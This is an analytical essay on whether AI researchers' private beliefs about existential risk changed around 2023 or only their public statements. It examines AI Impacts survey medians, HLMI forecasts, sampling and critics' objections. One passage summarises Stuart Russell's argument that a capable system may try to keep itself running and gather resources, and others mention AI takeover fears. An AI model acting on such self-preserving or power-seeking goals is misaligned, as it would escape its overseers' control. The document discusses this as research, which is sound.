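# Did AI Experts' Beliefs About AI Risk Change, or Only What They Said in Public?

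## The question, and four explanations of the 2023 statements

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will drive humanity extinct or permanently take away its control over its future. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computing, told people to expect machines to take control, but for most of the field's history few working researchers raised the subject under their own names. That changed in the spring of 2023. In March, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed a letter asking for a pause in the largest AI projects. Two months later, hundreds of executives and academics signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

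Surveys showed little sign that AI experts had changed their minds about AI risk, though the news suggested they had. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has for years asked people who publish at the main AI conferences how likely it is that advanced AI will turn out "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts, 2022) reported a median answer of 5% in both 2016 and 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported 5% again in autumn 2023, after both letters. The next round, from December 2024, had a median of 10% on its main question, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026). The question is why public warnings increased in 2023 while the median stayed the same.

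### What a researcher thinks, reports, says and supposes

"What the experts think" can mean four things. Private belief is what a researcher thinks about AI risk, whatever she tells others. A confidential report is what she says when colleagues and employers will not know the answer is hers, as in a survey. Public expression is what she says or signs under her own name. Perceived opinion is what she thinks her colleagues believe, which matters because people consider it when deciding how much to say.

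People can change what they say in public without changing what they believe. For example, a manager tells her team of eight that a product will be ready in June. Six of them doubt it, but nobody objects at the meeting, so each doubter concludes that the others believe it. In an anonymous questionnaire a week later, all six put the odds of June well below half, though one gives a higher number than she believes because she suspects the manager can identify her answers. A month later, one of the six says in a meeting that June is hopeless, and the other five agree within ten minutes. A visitor who saw only the two meetings would conclude that the team had lost confidence, although nobody's estimate had changed.

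*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes a similar case in AI. At a dinner with an elected official, the writer urged the other guests to say what they really feared. The boldest of them suggested that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was the bigger worry, and that the process could start in as little as three years. The guests had softened what they said to suit an opinion the official did not hold. This is one anecdote from someone who wants people to speak more bluntly, and the writer admits that others suspect such officials of saying what their supporters like to hear.

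Outsiders make the same sort of mistake about researchers. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people have often assumed, or said, that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. Researchers may also discount other people's worry. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The question doesn't specify whose concerns, so respondents may have had the general public in mind. Still, someone who believes that most worried people are confused has a reason not to share her own 5% estimate.

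There are also less dramatic reasons for silence. Some researchers have no settled belief to conceal. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many highly skilled experts had had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). They can give a number when a survey asks for one, but may never have thought about it before. Others have a belief but worry more about other things, so they can put 5% on catastrophe when asked and otherwise not bring it up, without hiding anything. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, Portfolio notes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question.

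### Four ways to get from the surveys to the statements

One account is that new evidence changed people's beliefs. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and researchers who had expected such abilities to take decades had to revise their views. An earlier wave of progress had already changed some people's minds. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a *New Scientist* comment from that April, reports that its author had not expected to see human-level AI in their lifetime until deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, took off in 2012.

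But the same author, after ten years in the field, attributed experts' silence about extinction to mainly "cultural and historical" reasons. This suggests a second explanation, that researchers were already concerned and in 2023 it became safer to say so. The organisers of the May statement gave a similar account in their preamble, writing that it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. Common knowledge requires more than wide agreement, because everybody must also know that the others know. The people in the office lacked that knowledge until somebody spoke.

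Fortune (2026) describes the same barrier using an idea from the policy analyst Joseph Overton, who held that only part of the range of opinion on any issue is politically safe at a given time, and that the safe part shifts as people repeat ideas that once sounded fringe. By this account, the extinction claim circulated among AI researchers for years while it was mostly outside the "career-safe" range. The forum post *The Overton Window widens* lists newspaper coverage and famous names to reassure the people its writer kept meeting who feared looking strange if they admitted they were worried. Social pressure can lead people to publicly state a view other than their own, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification.

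The organisers' account is somewhat less credible because they were recruiting signatories and it makes their project look good. It has limited outside support. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, a digest of the New York Times report, describes the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had until then spoken only in private. ABC News' *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google that year so that he could voice his concerns. His departure shows that a job can restrain what someone says in public, but not that his beliefs had stayed the same, since a person may also quit over a new belief.

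The third explanation is imitation or social pressure. In a 2023 article that the news site OODA Loop excerpted, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven asked why people were suddenly talking about existential risk, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google researcher, compared the talk to ghost stories. Some people may have come to share the fear because respected colleagues had it, in which case their private beliefs did change, though for social reasons. Others may have voiced a concern they did not share, or exaggerated it, because everyone around them was signing or because it suited them. On the day of the May statement, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the whole thing was a marketing ploy, the idea being that a company gains by describing its product as powerful enough to end the world. A commercial motive is neither imitation nor peer pressure,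 but it too would lead people to express more concern than they felt.

Finally, individuals may have changed little while different people were speaking publicly or answering the questions. The March 2023 letter had few signatures from the leading AI laboratories, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, while the May statement had many. The Center for AI Safety kept the May statement to 22 words so that experts who disagreed about the details could all sign, and a shorter text will attract a wider range of signatories even if none of them has changed their mind.

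Who is surveyed can change the result a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a Harvard event asked their audience nearly the same question as AI Impacts, the median answer before the event began was in the 40–60% band, against 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of existential risk. The wording also differed slightly, the audience chose from bands where the researchers had typed a number, and more than two years had passed, so self-selection probably explains a good part of the gap but not all of it. The AI Impacts surveys also expanded in 2023, from authors at two publication venues to authors at six, although Grace and colleagues saw no notable effect of this on opinion.

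The accounts lead one to expect different things in three places.

| Explanation | Confidential surveys before and after 2023 | A person's earlier private record | Who speaks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Estimates shift once the new systems appear | Less concern before, then a change that has a date and a reason | Those who know the new systems best, or whose forecasts failed worst |
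| Safer to speak | Concern is there before 2023 and stays about level | The same concern, in old emails, notes and private talk | Those with least to lose: the retired, the tenured, people who have just resigned |
| Imitation or pressure | If people adopt the view, estimates rise after the statements; if they only voice it, estimates stay level and below the public tone | No earlier concern, and no reason for the change except other people's | Prestigious figures, then those who work with or for them |
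| Different people | The same respondents repeat their answers; a median moves only if the pool does | Agrees with what the person was already saying openly, to a smaller audience | People long on record, whom journalists now call |

The survey results only partly separate these explanations. The steady 5% median counts against a broad change of belief about how badly advanced AI will turn out, but it would look the same whether researchers had been holding back before, were now exaggerating, or reporters had found new people to quote. Telling these apart requires private records, which are scarce. Much of what passes for them is memory, which people tend to revise once they have taken a public position.

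The four explanations can all be true at once. Suppose GPT-4 alarms a few well-known researchers, and they say so. Colleagues who have worried for years then find it less embarrassing to speak up. Some younger researchers who had no view adopt the one they hear from people they admire, and a reporter who used to call a sceptic calls one of the new signatories instead. Each explanation is true of somebody here, and more than one may be true of the same person. The question is how much of the 2023 jump each one accounts for, and for which people.

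### Belief about risk has two parts

The word "belief" hides a further complication. A person's estimate that AI will cause a catastrophe by some year T depends on whether sufficiently capable AI will exist by then, and on how dangerous it will be if it does:

P(catastrophe by year T) = P(capable AI by year T) × conditional risk

P stands for probability. The surveys' term for "capable AI" is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to leave out tasks where being human is the qualification, such as sitting on a jury. Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that such AI is built, whenever that happens. One survey question measures this almost exactly. It begins, "Assume for the purpose of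 this question that HLMI will at some point exist", and respondents then divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad.

A researcher can change her forecast of when HLMI will arrive without changing her estimate of the conditional risk, meaning the chance of catastrophe if HLMI is built, and vice versa. For example, a researcher in 2022 might have given a 20% chance of HLMI by 2040 and a conditional risk of 5%, which made her probability of catastrophe by 2040 1%. She then sees ChatGPT and GPT-4 and decides that HLMI by 2040 is 60% likely, but learns nothing about whether it would be safe. Her probability of catastrophe by 2040 triples to 3%. She can honestly tell a journalist that she has become much more worried and still honestly write 5% on the survey form, because the question asks only about the risk if HLMI is built. Another researcher might keep the date at 2060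 and triple the conditional risk, perhaps after seeing companies cut corners on testing.

Something like the first case did happen in the aggregate. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents gave HLMI an even chance moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year in the previous six. Over the same interval, the median probability of extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, so respondents expected HLMI sooner without expecting more danger. In the 2024 round, they expected it sooner still and also expected more danger. Portfolio gives 2042 as the even-chance date, along with the higher median on extinction.

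Beliefs about when capable AI will arrive can also drive the public mood. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, from November 2026, describes people who had long thought an AI takeover possible in perhaps a decade and now feared one within the next few years. Much of the new alarm came from a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that development at Anthropic was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. The report is evidence about when capable AI will arrive and bears only indirectly on how dangerous it would be.

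The product is a simplification. It omits catastrophes that happen without HLMI, for instance because someone uses a weaker system to make a pathogen. It also treats the harm as immediate, though HLMI that arrived in 2039 might do its damage in 2045. A more serious problem is that the two parts are probably not independent. If HLMI comes sooner, people have less time to learn how to control it, so a researcher who now expects it earlier has some reason to raise her estimate of the conditional risk too. If she doesn't, she must think either that the extra years would not have helped, or that the evidence for faster progress also gave some reassurance about safety.

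The one-sentence statement that hundreds of people signed in May 2023 contains neither a date nor a probability. A researcher who put the conditional risk at 2% could sign it, and so could one who put it at 60%. Someone whose estimate had not changed since 2016 could also sign it, having had no such statement to sign before.

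## What AI researchers told confidential surveys from 2016 to 2024

Survey organisers had been asking AI researchers for numbers and dates for more than a decade before the May 2023 statement, which contained neither. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled experts because opinion seemed split. Some people expected machines to overtake humans within a few decades, with serious risks for humanity, while others ignored the idea or considered it science fiction. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom used a different definition of HLMI and a different pool of experts from the surveys AI Impacts began in 2016, so the results can't be treated as one series. Still,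 experts had already given forecasts in the 2040s about a decade before the AI Impacts surveys first produced one in 2023.

### Who answered, and when

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) has had four rounds, each sent by AI Impacts to people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The 2016 round went to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences, and 352 people responded, about one in five. In 2022, Grace and colleagues surveyed authors at the same two conferences and collected 738 responses (a 17% response rate) between 12 June and 3 August, closing the survey almost four months before ChatGPT came out.

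For the next, much larger round, described in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). They found 20,066 email addresses, covering 92% of the people who had published at the six venues in 2022. In a pilot, they offered payment to about 1,000 people and nothing to another 1,000. After comparing the response rates, they offered everyone $50. About 1,600 addresses failed, and 2,778 (15%) of the remaining 18,459 people answered at least one question. The survey closed on 24 October 2023, nearly five months after the extinction statement. AI Impacts publishes the answers without names, so respondents risked little with colleagues or employers by being frank.

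Authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person on the list, but their answers hardly differed. Among them, 59% put at least 5% on an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among people who had spent at least twenty years in their current field.

The information here on the fourth round comes from a press article in Portfolio about the paper that AI Impacts published in September 2026. The team ran the survey in December 2024 and wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. They received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. They warn that the sample probably has too few researchers from the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less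 at these venues. This weakens any test of whether new evidence changed researchers' minds, since the people who saw the newest systems first are the most likely to be missing.

The 2024 survey results were slow to come out. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked on a forum, in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, for anything more recent than the 5% result, and Grace replied that the new results should be out soon. They appeared fourteen months later. Until then, anyone who cited the surveys was using a figure from October 2023, and some people kept using it afterwards.

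The spacing of the rounds also limits what they can show. The first two were six years apart. ChatGPT, GPT-4, the two open letters and the first serious moves by governments to regulate AI all came between the second round in August 2022 and the third in October 2023. Any change between those two rounds could have come from the new systems or from colleagues' warnings. A round in February 2023, after ChatGPT but before the letters, would have helped to separate these effects, but AI Impacts did not run one.

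### How AI Impacts asked about catastrophe

The ESPAI question about HLMI's long-run effect on humanity, here called the impact question, dates from 2016 and has the longest record of any ESPAI question about risk. Respondents answer it on the assumption that HLMI will exist, so it measures conditional risk. Its five outcomes range from "extremely good" (for example, "rapid growth in human flourishing") through "more or less neutral" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

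An "extremely bad" outcome could fall short of extinction, so in 2022 the organisers added questions asking for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They wrote three versions, which differ in the cause they name and in whether they set a time limit. They added the version with a time limit in 2023. That year's answers were as follows.

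| Cause of the catastrophe | Time limit | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" (the general version) | none | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 5% | 14.4% |

Each respondent saw only one version, but AI Impacts notes in its FAQ that everyone who completed the survey also answered the impact question, so the team has two measures of each person's view. In the middle row of the table, people asked about losing control of AI gave higher answers than people asked the general question, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. A gap between 5% and 10% is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in belief.

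The two kinds of question also measure slightly different things. The extinction question isn't conditional on HLMI, so it also covers harm from weaker systems, and respondents who doubt that HLMI will ever exist can give a lower answer for that reason. Neither question is much use for detecting a change in when people expect HLMI. Even with a hundred-year limit, answers would hardly change if the expected date moved from 2060 to 2047.

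### The four rounds side by side

A blank cell in the table means that AI Impacts had not yet introduced the question. Means stand in brackets after medians.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers received | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) |
| Response rate | about 21% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Even chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 or 2059 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance that all occupations can be automated by | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
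| "Extremely bad" outcome from HLMI | 5% | 5% (14%) | 5% (9%) | no figure |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | | 5% | 5% (16.2%) | 10% (18.3%) |
| Share giving at least 10% to an outcome that bad | no figure | 48% | 38–51%, depending on wording | 51% |
| Share wanting more safety research | 49% | 69% | 70% | 72% |

The shares of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% are not directly comparable across years. The 2022 figure comes from the impact question, the 2023 range covers all the wordings, and the 2024 figure pools the three versions of the extinction question.

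### Expected dates moved most between 2022 and 2023

The HLMI dates in the table are the years in which the respondents' average forecast reaches a 50% probability, not the median respondent's guess. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance in ten years, 50% in thirty and 90% in eighty. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and average all the curves. The 2022 forecast was 37 years ahead, or 2059, which is the date in Portfolio, though Grace and colleagues also give it as 2060.

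On either reading, nearly all of the change since 2016 came after the 2022 survey, and most of it came in 2023, when the forecast moved up to 2047. In 2016, respondents thought HLMI was 45 years away, and in 2024 they thought it was 18. Grace and colleagues tested the change between 2022 and 2023 among respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities, and found that chance alone would very rarely produce one so large (p = 0.0001).

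Something in those months clearly changed what researchers expected AI to be able to do, but their detailed forecasts moved much less than the general one. In both rounds the team also asked about 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to replicating a machine learning paper. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents moved their forecasts earlier for 21 of these tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. Compared with 2016, their forecasts were later for 15 of the 18 tasks on the original list. The year by which they gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving moved only two years, from 2029 to 2027.

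One explanation is that a forecast for 2060 has room to move thirteen years earlier, while a forecast for a task expected in eight years does not. A less flattering explanation is that ChatGPT changed people's general impression of AI more than their views about any particular task. The survey data fit both explanations, and both are probably partly true.

In 2022, researchers gave an even chance of automating every occupation by 2164, 28 years later than the 2016 forecast. The date then moved 48 years earlier in 2023 and another 18 years earlier in 2024. In every round, it was more than fifty years after the forecast for HLMI. This gap is puzzling because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people ought to be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for it. They point out that respondents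 thought about particular occupations before giving the later date, and that only the HLMI question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Such a large difference between forecasts of nearly the same event is a good reason not to rely on any single year. Both forecasts moved earlier after 2022, and that shared direction is more trustworthy than the dates themselves.

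Although researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, their views about what would follow it seem to have barely changed. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological improvement would speed up dramatically, for instance tenfold, within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within thirty, the same as in 2016. The median respondent in 2022 and 2023 still saw an "about even chance" that the prediction of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development, was broadly correct.

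### The risk answers stayed at 5%, then rose

The median on the impact question stayed at 5% through 2023 while the mean fell, so if anything the average respondent became less worried in the year of the open letters. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. But Grace and colleagues found that 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and that 59% of the pessimists gave at least 5% to an extremely good one. Many of the people who put 5% on something like extinction would therefore have sincerely described themselves as optimistic about AI, and a colleague who heard only that description would not have known about the 5%.

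Researchers' answers to the extinction question varied widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares the 1,321 answers to the general version from 2023 with AI systems' answers to the same question. The researchers' median was 5%, but the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, so the median describes the views of very few of them.

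The 10% median in December 2024, on the same general question, is the strongest sign in the whole record that confidential estimates of the danger rose, and it looks dramatic, because the median doubled. The mean moved much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Portfolio also gives a mean of 18.2% for the three versions together, based on 1,489 answers. The same sum for 2023, weighting the three means by the number of answers, comes to between 16% and 17%. (The 1,580 people in the analysis are the whole sample, so fewer than that answered the general version.)

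The median could double while the mean rose by two points because people tend to answer in round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%, and the median was already close to the jump between them. In 2022, 48% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, and the median was 5%. In 2024, 51% put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, and the median was 10%. Those are different questions, so the three-point difference doesn't measure change, but it shows how few people need to move to 10% for the median to double.

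Chance may also account for some of the rise. If answers in 2024 were about as scattered as Kauk found them to be in 2023, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, two samples of this size could differ by about one point through chance alone. The two-point rise is about twice that, so it is probably real, but it would be safer to see it again in another survey round before relying on it much.

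Even if the rise is real, its timing doesn't show what caused it. It came between October 2023 and December 2024, when researchers saw models improve further and kept hearing famous colleagues say that AI might kill everyone. The group of respondents had also changed, because AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in a later year, and only one in ten of them answered. If the letters alone had persuaded people, some sign of it might have appeared by October 2023, five months after the second letter, but the median on the general question was still 5%. That is weak evidence against quick imitation, but researchers may have imitated their colleagues more slowly.

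Portfolio's article also has no 2024 figure for the impact question, which has results going back to 2016. The increase is on a question that AI Impacts introduced in 2022. The three results of 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes and the rise from 5% to 10% for extinction therefore come from different questions, and joining them into a single series would wrongly suggest a sudden jump after eight years without change.

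### More safety research, but no agreement to slow down

Support for safety research did rise, mostly between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' 2022 post reported that 69% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more or much more priority than it had, up from 49% in 2016. The share was 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. The 20-point rise came before ChatGPT, when hardly any of these researchers were signing statements about extinction, and the share rose only one point in 2023, when hundreds of them signed.

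This is perhaps the best survey evidence that researchers' attitudes had shifted before their public language did, but it isn't evidence about extinction in particular. The definition of safety research that respondents read in 2023 includes work on long-term existential risk, but also on bias in AI systems, making models easier to interpret, and policy for spreading the benefits of AI. Someone who cared only about unfair hiring software could reasonably answer "much more". Answers are also relative to the priority safety research has at the time, so if the field grew between 2016 and 2024, a person who gave the same answer in both years was asking for more in the second.

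AI Impacts also asked researchers about an argument closer to the worry about extinction, made by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell argues that a highly capable system may have goals that don't quite match human values, and that it will try to keep itself running and gather resources because doing so helps with almost any goal. Of the 1,322 people who answered in 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 14% said it was unimportant or not real. Asked about the value of working on it now, 31% said it was more valuable than working on other problems in AI and 30% said it was less valuable. A majority thought it was harder than other problems. So a researcher could agree with Russell about the problem and still see no reason to switch to working on it, or to bring it up.

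Respondents were divided about the speed of AI development in both of the last two rounds. In 2023, AI Impacts asked which pace of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. In 2024, according to Portfolio, the shares were 34%, 29% and 34%. Support for a slower pace overall did not grow, although the share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. This fits the survey's other 2024 results, in which the centre of opinion moved a little and a minority felt more strongly.

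Researchers were also always more worried about other harms than about extinction. In 2023 the team asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios for the next thirty years deserved. Of the respondents, 86% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The 2024 figures were 83% and 77%, while 46% were that concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals. The leading worries had eased slightly while the median estimate of the probability of extinction rose, which suggests that researchers had not simply become gloomier about everything.

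### After December 2024

The December 2024 round of ESPAI appears to be the latest, so the survey does not cover 2025 or 2026. Smaller polls partly cover those years. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, describes an online poll that the news outlet Cybernews ran between 1 and 9 October 2026 among 103 people who had published or contributed to work on AI. Almost 40% of them wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. About 30% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible.

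The Cybernews poll can't extend a series built on thousands of responses, because it had only 103 respondents and used different questions. The closest match to the impact question was one on AI's long-term effect on humanity. Nearly half of the respondents expected it to be good, and 9.7%, about ten people, expected it to be extremely negative. Respondents were giving the outcome they expected, so a researcher who put the chance of human extinction at 10%, the median answer in December 2024, would have had no reason to choose "extremely negative".

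## Whether a survey median would show a change of belief

The figure people quote most often from ESPAI is the median, the middle answer when all the answers are ordered by size. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, it was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. On the general extinction question, it rose from 5% to 10% in 2024. To tell what these figures mean for belief, we need to know how a median behaves both when people change their minds and when they don't.

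### Two people in a hundred can double a median

People who have to name a probability tend to pick a round number. Suppose 100 researchers answer a question about extinction, and 51 write 5% or less while 49 write 10% or more. When the answers are ranked, the median is halfway between the 50th and 51st, which are both 5%. Then two of the people who wrote 5% reconsider and write 10%. The 50th and 51st answers are now both 10%, so the median has doubled, although the other 98 people did not change their answers and the mean rose by only a tenth of a percentage point.

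A large change in belief can also leave the median where it was. If the forty-nine worried researchers all raised their answers from 10% to 40%, the mean would rise by almost 15 points and the median would still be 5%.

The real answers cluster in much the same way. On the 2023 question about the long-run effect of HLMI, Grace and colleagues found that 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance and 38% gave it at least 10%. So about a fifth of the answers were at least 5% but below 10%, most of them presumably exactly 5%, and the median would have been 5% wherever in that group the middle answer fell.

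Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, but the median stayed at 5%. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, that drop is too large to be chance alone. The median also stayed at 5% between 2016 and 2022, while the median probability of an extremely *good* outcome halved from 20% to 10%. This suggests that researchers had become less hopeful before ChatGPT, which the 5% median did not show.

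The doubling in 2024 is the reverse case. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives only one figure for the share of respondents who answered 10% or more, combining all three versions of the extinction question, so a fair comparison has to combine the 2023 versions too.

| Question | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | At least 10%, 2023 | At least 10%, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
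| Extinction, general version | 1,321 | 5% | 47% | 50% or more |
| Extinction through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% | no figure |
| Extinction within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% | no figure |
| All three extinction versions | 2,637 | 5% | 46.5% | 51% |
| Impact question | 2,704 | 5% | 38% | no figure |

The 46.5% is an average of the three 2023 shares, weighted by the number of answers. It is comparable with the 51% only if AI Impacts divided respondents among the versions in roughly the same proportions in both years. The "50% or more" for the general version comes from its median of 10%, which means that at least half the answers were 10% or higher.

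So the apparent doubling of the median is a rise of four or five points in the share of people who put the risk at 10% or more. The shift is small but unlikely to be luck, since chance alone would make two samples of this size differ by that much only about once in a hundred times. Question wording alone had the same effect within a single month of 2023, when 47% of one group and 51% of another put the risk at 10% or more, with medians of 5% and 10%.

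(Grace and colleagues describe these shares as "greater than" 10% in one passage and "at least" 10% in another. It has to be "at least". If 51% of people had answered more than 10%, the median for loss of control would have been above 10%.)

Other summaries of the same answers would be more informative than the median. Portfolio reports that 26% of the 2024 respondents gave a probability of 25% or more. By tracking that share from round to round, AI Impacts could show whether the most worried researchers were becoming more worried, which the median cannot show.

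### A shorter timeline should not change the answer

The impact question measures only the conditional risk, so a researcher who comes to expect HLMI sooner has no reason to change her answer. Suppose she put that risk at 5% throughout and accepted each round's average forecast of HLMI's arrival. In 2022 she would have thought there was a 2.5% chance of catastrophe by 2060. In 2023 she would have given the same chance of catastrophe by 2047, and at the end of 2024, by 2042. If she was 35 in 2022, the date would have moved from her retirement to her fifties.

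So the flat 2023 median is weak evidence that new AI systems had not alarmed researchers. It is evidence against one kind of alarm, the belief that HLMI will be more dangerous than they had thought. A question about catastrophe by 2035 would have tested for the other kind, but ESPAI has never included one.

Small differences in wording can change survey answers a lot. In 2023, when AI Impacts asked people for the year in which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, their answers put it 17 years away. When it gave people fixed years and asked for the probabilities, the 50% date was 34 years away. The gap between the two formats is wider than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The format doesn't explain that change, because AI Impacts used both formats in both years, and even the later of the two 2023 dates was earlier than the combined forecast from 2022. But it is hard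 to say which of the two dates the researchers believed.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also warns about framing, and cites the gap of about 69 years between forecasts for HLMI and for the automation of all labour. But it describes HLMI as AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. ESPAI respondents read a stricter definition, and that definition makes the gap harder to explain.

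### Each round has new respondents

A different set of people replies to ESPAI each time, so the median could move even if no researcher changed her mind.

The most visible change to the sample, the expansion from two venues to six in 2023, probably had little effect on the results, since the 58% of respondents who had published at the original two had very similar opinions to the whole sample. Other groups differed more. AI Impacts reports that people with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, expected HLMI sooner and gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment. Women were about 66% as likely to respond and expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. If either group's share of the field or willingness to reply changes between rounds, the results will change too.

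Grace and colleagues note that in 2019 Zhang and colleagues, in a survey outside the ESPAI series, put nearly the same question about HLMI to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Of the 2,652 people they contacted, 524 took part, and the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Either researchers became less worried after 2016 and more worried again by 2022, or differences in the sample and the questionnaire are enough to move the median between 2% and 5%. In either case, researchers' opinions may have changed more than the three ESPAI medians of 5% suggest.

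More people also dropped out of the 2022 survey. Only 73% of those who began it finished, compared with 95% in 2023, and 559 of the 738 respondents answered the impact question. If the other 179 would all have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 10% chance, the share giving it 10% or more in 2022 would have been 36% instead of 48%, and the 38% in 2023 would not have been a fall. There is no evidence that everyone who left was so unworried. Still, AI Impacts uses the 2023 figures to argue that drop-out can't have biased the answers, and that argument is much weaker for 2022.

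The 2024 rise is sensitive to who replied. Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. Suppose that beliefs had not changed since 2023, so that 46.5% of researchers still put the risk at 10% or more. If 11% of those researchers and 9.2% of the rest answered the survey, the result would be 51%, the figure AI Impacts reported. Such a small difference in response rates would be very hard to detect. The bias could also have run the other way, making the real rise bigger, particularly since the 2024 sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies.

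### What critics objected to, and the replies

Early in 2024, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections to the 2023 round from researchers on the survey's mailing list. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He objected that many were written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction, and that some required him to assume HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction or what the AI would be able to do.

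Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. That is a fair reason to ask, but it doesn't make the 5% a risk assessment. Dietterich's objection matters less for whether beliefs changed. If the wording raises everybody's answers, it does so in every round, so the effect cancels out in a comparison between rounds. The same is true of any other constant bias. Only biases that vary between rounds, such as those from response rates and drop-out, can create a false trend.

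Dietterich's refusal is an example of non-response related to opinion, but it doesn't show how common such refusals are. AI Impacts' 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned human extinction. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link to explain why. Twelve did so, and two of them cited, among other motives, wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common such refusals are.

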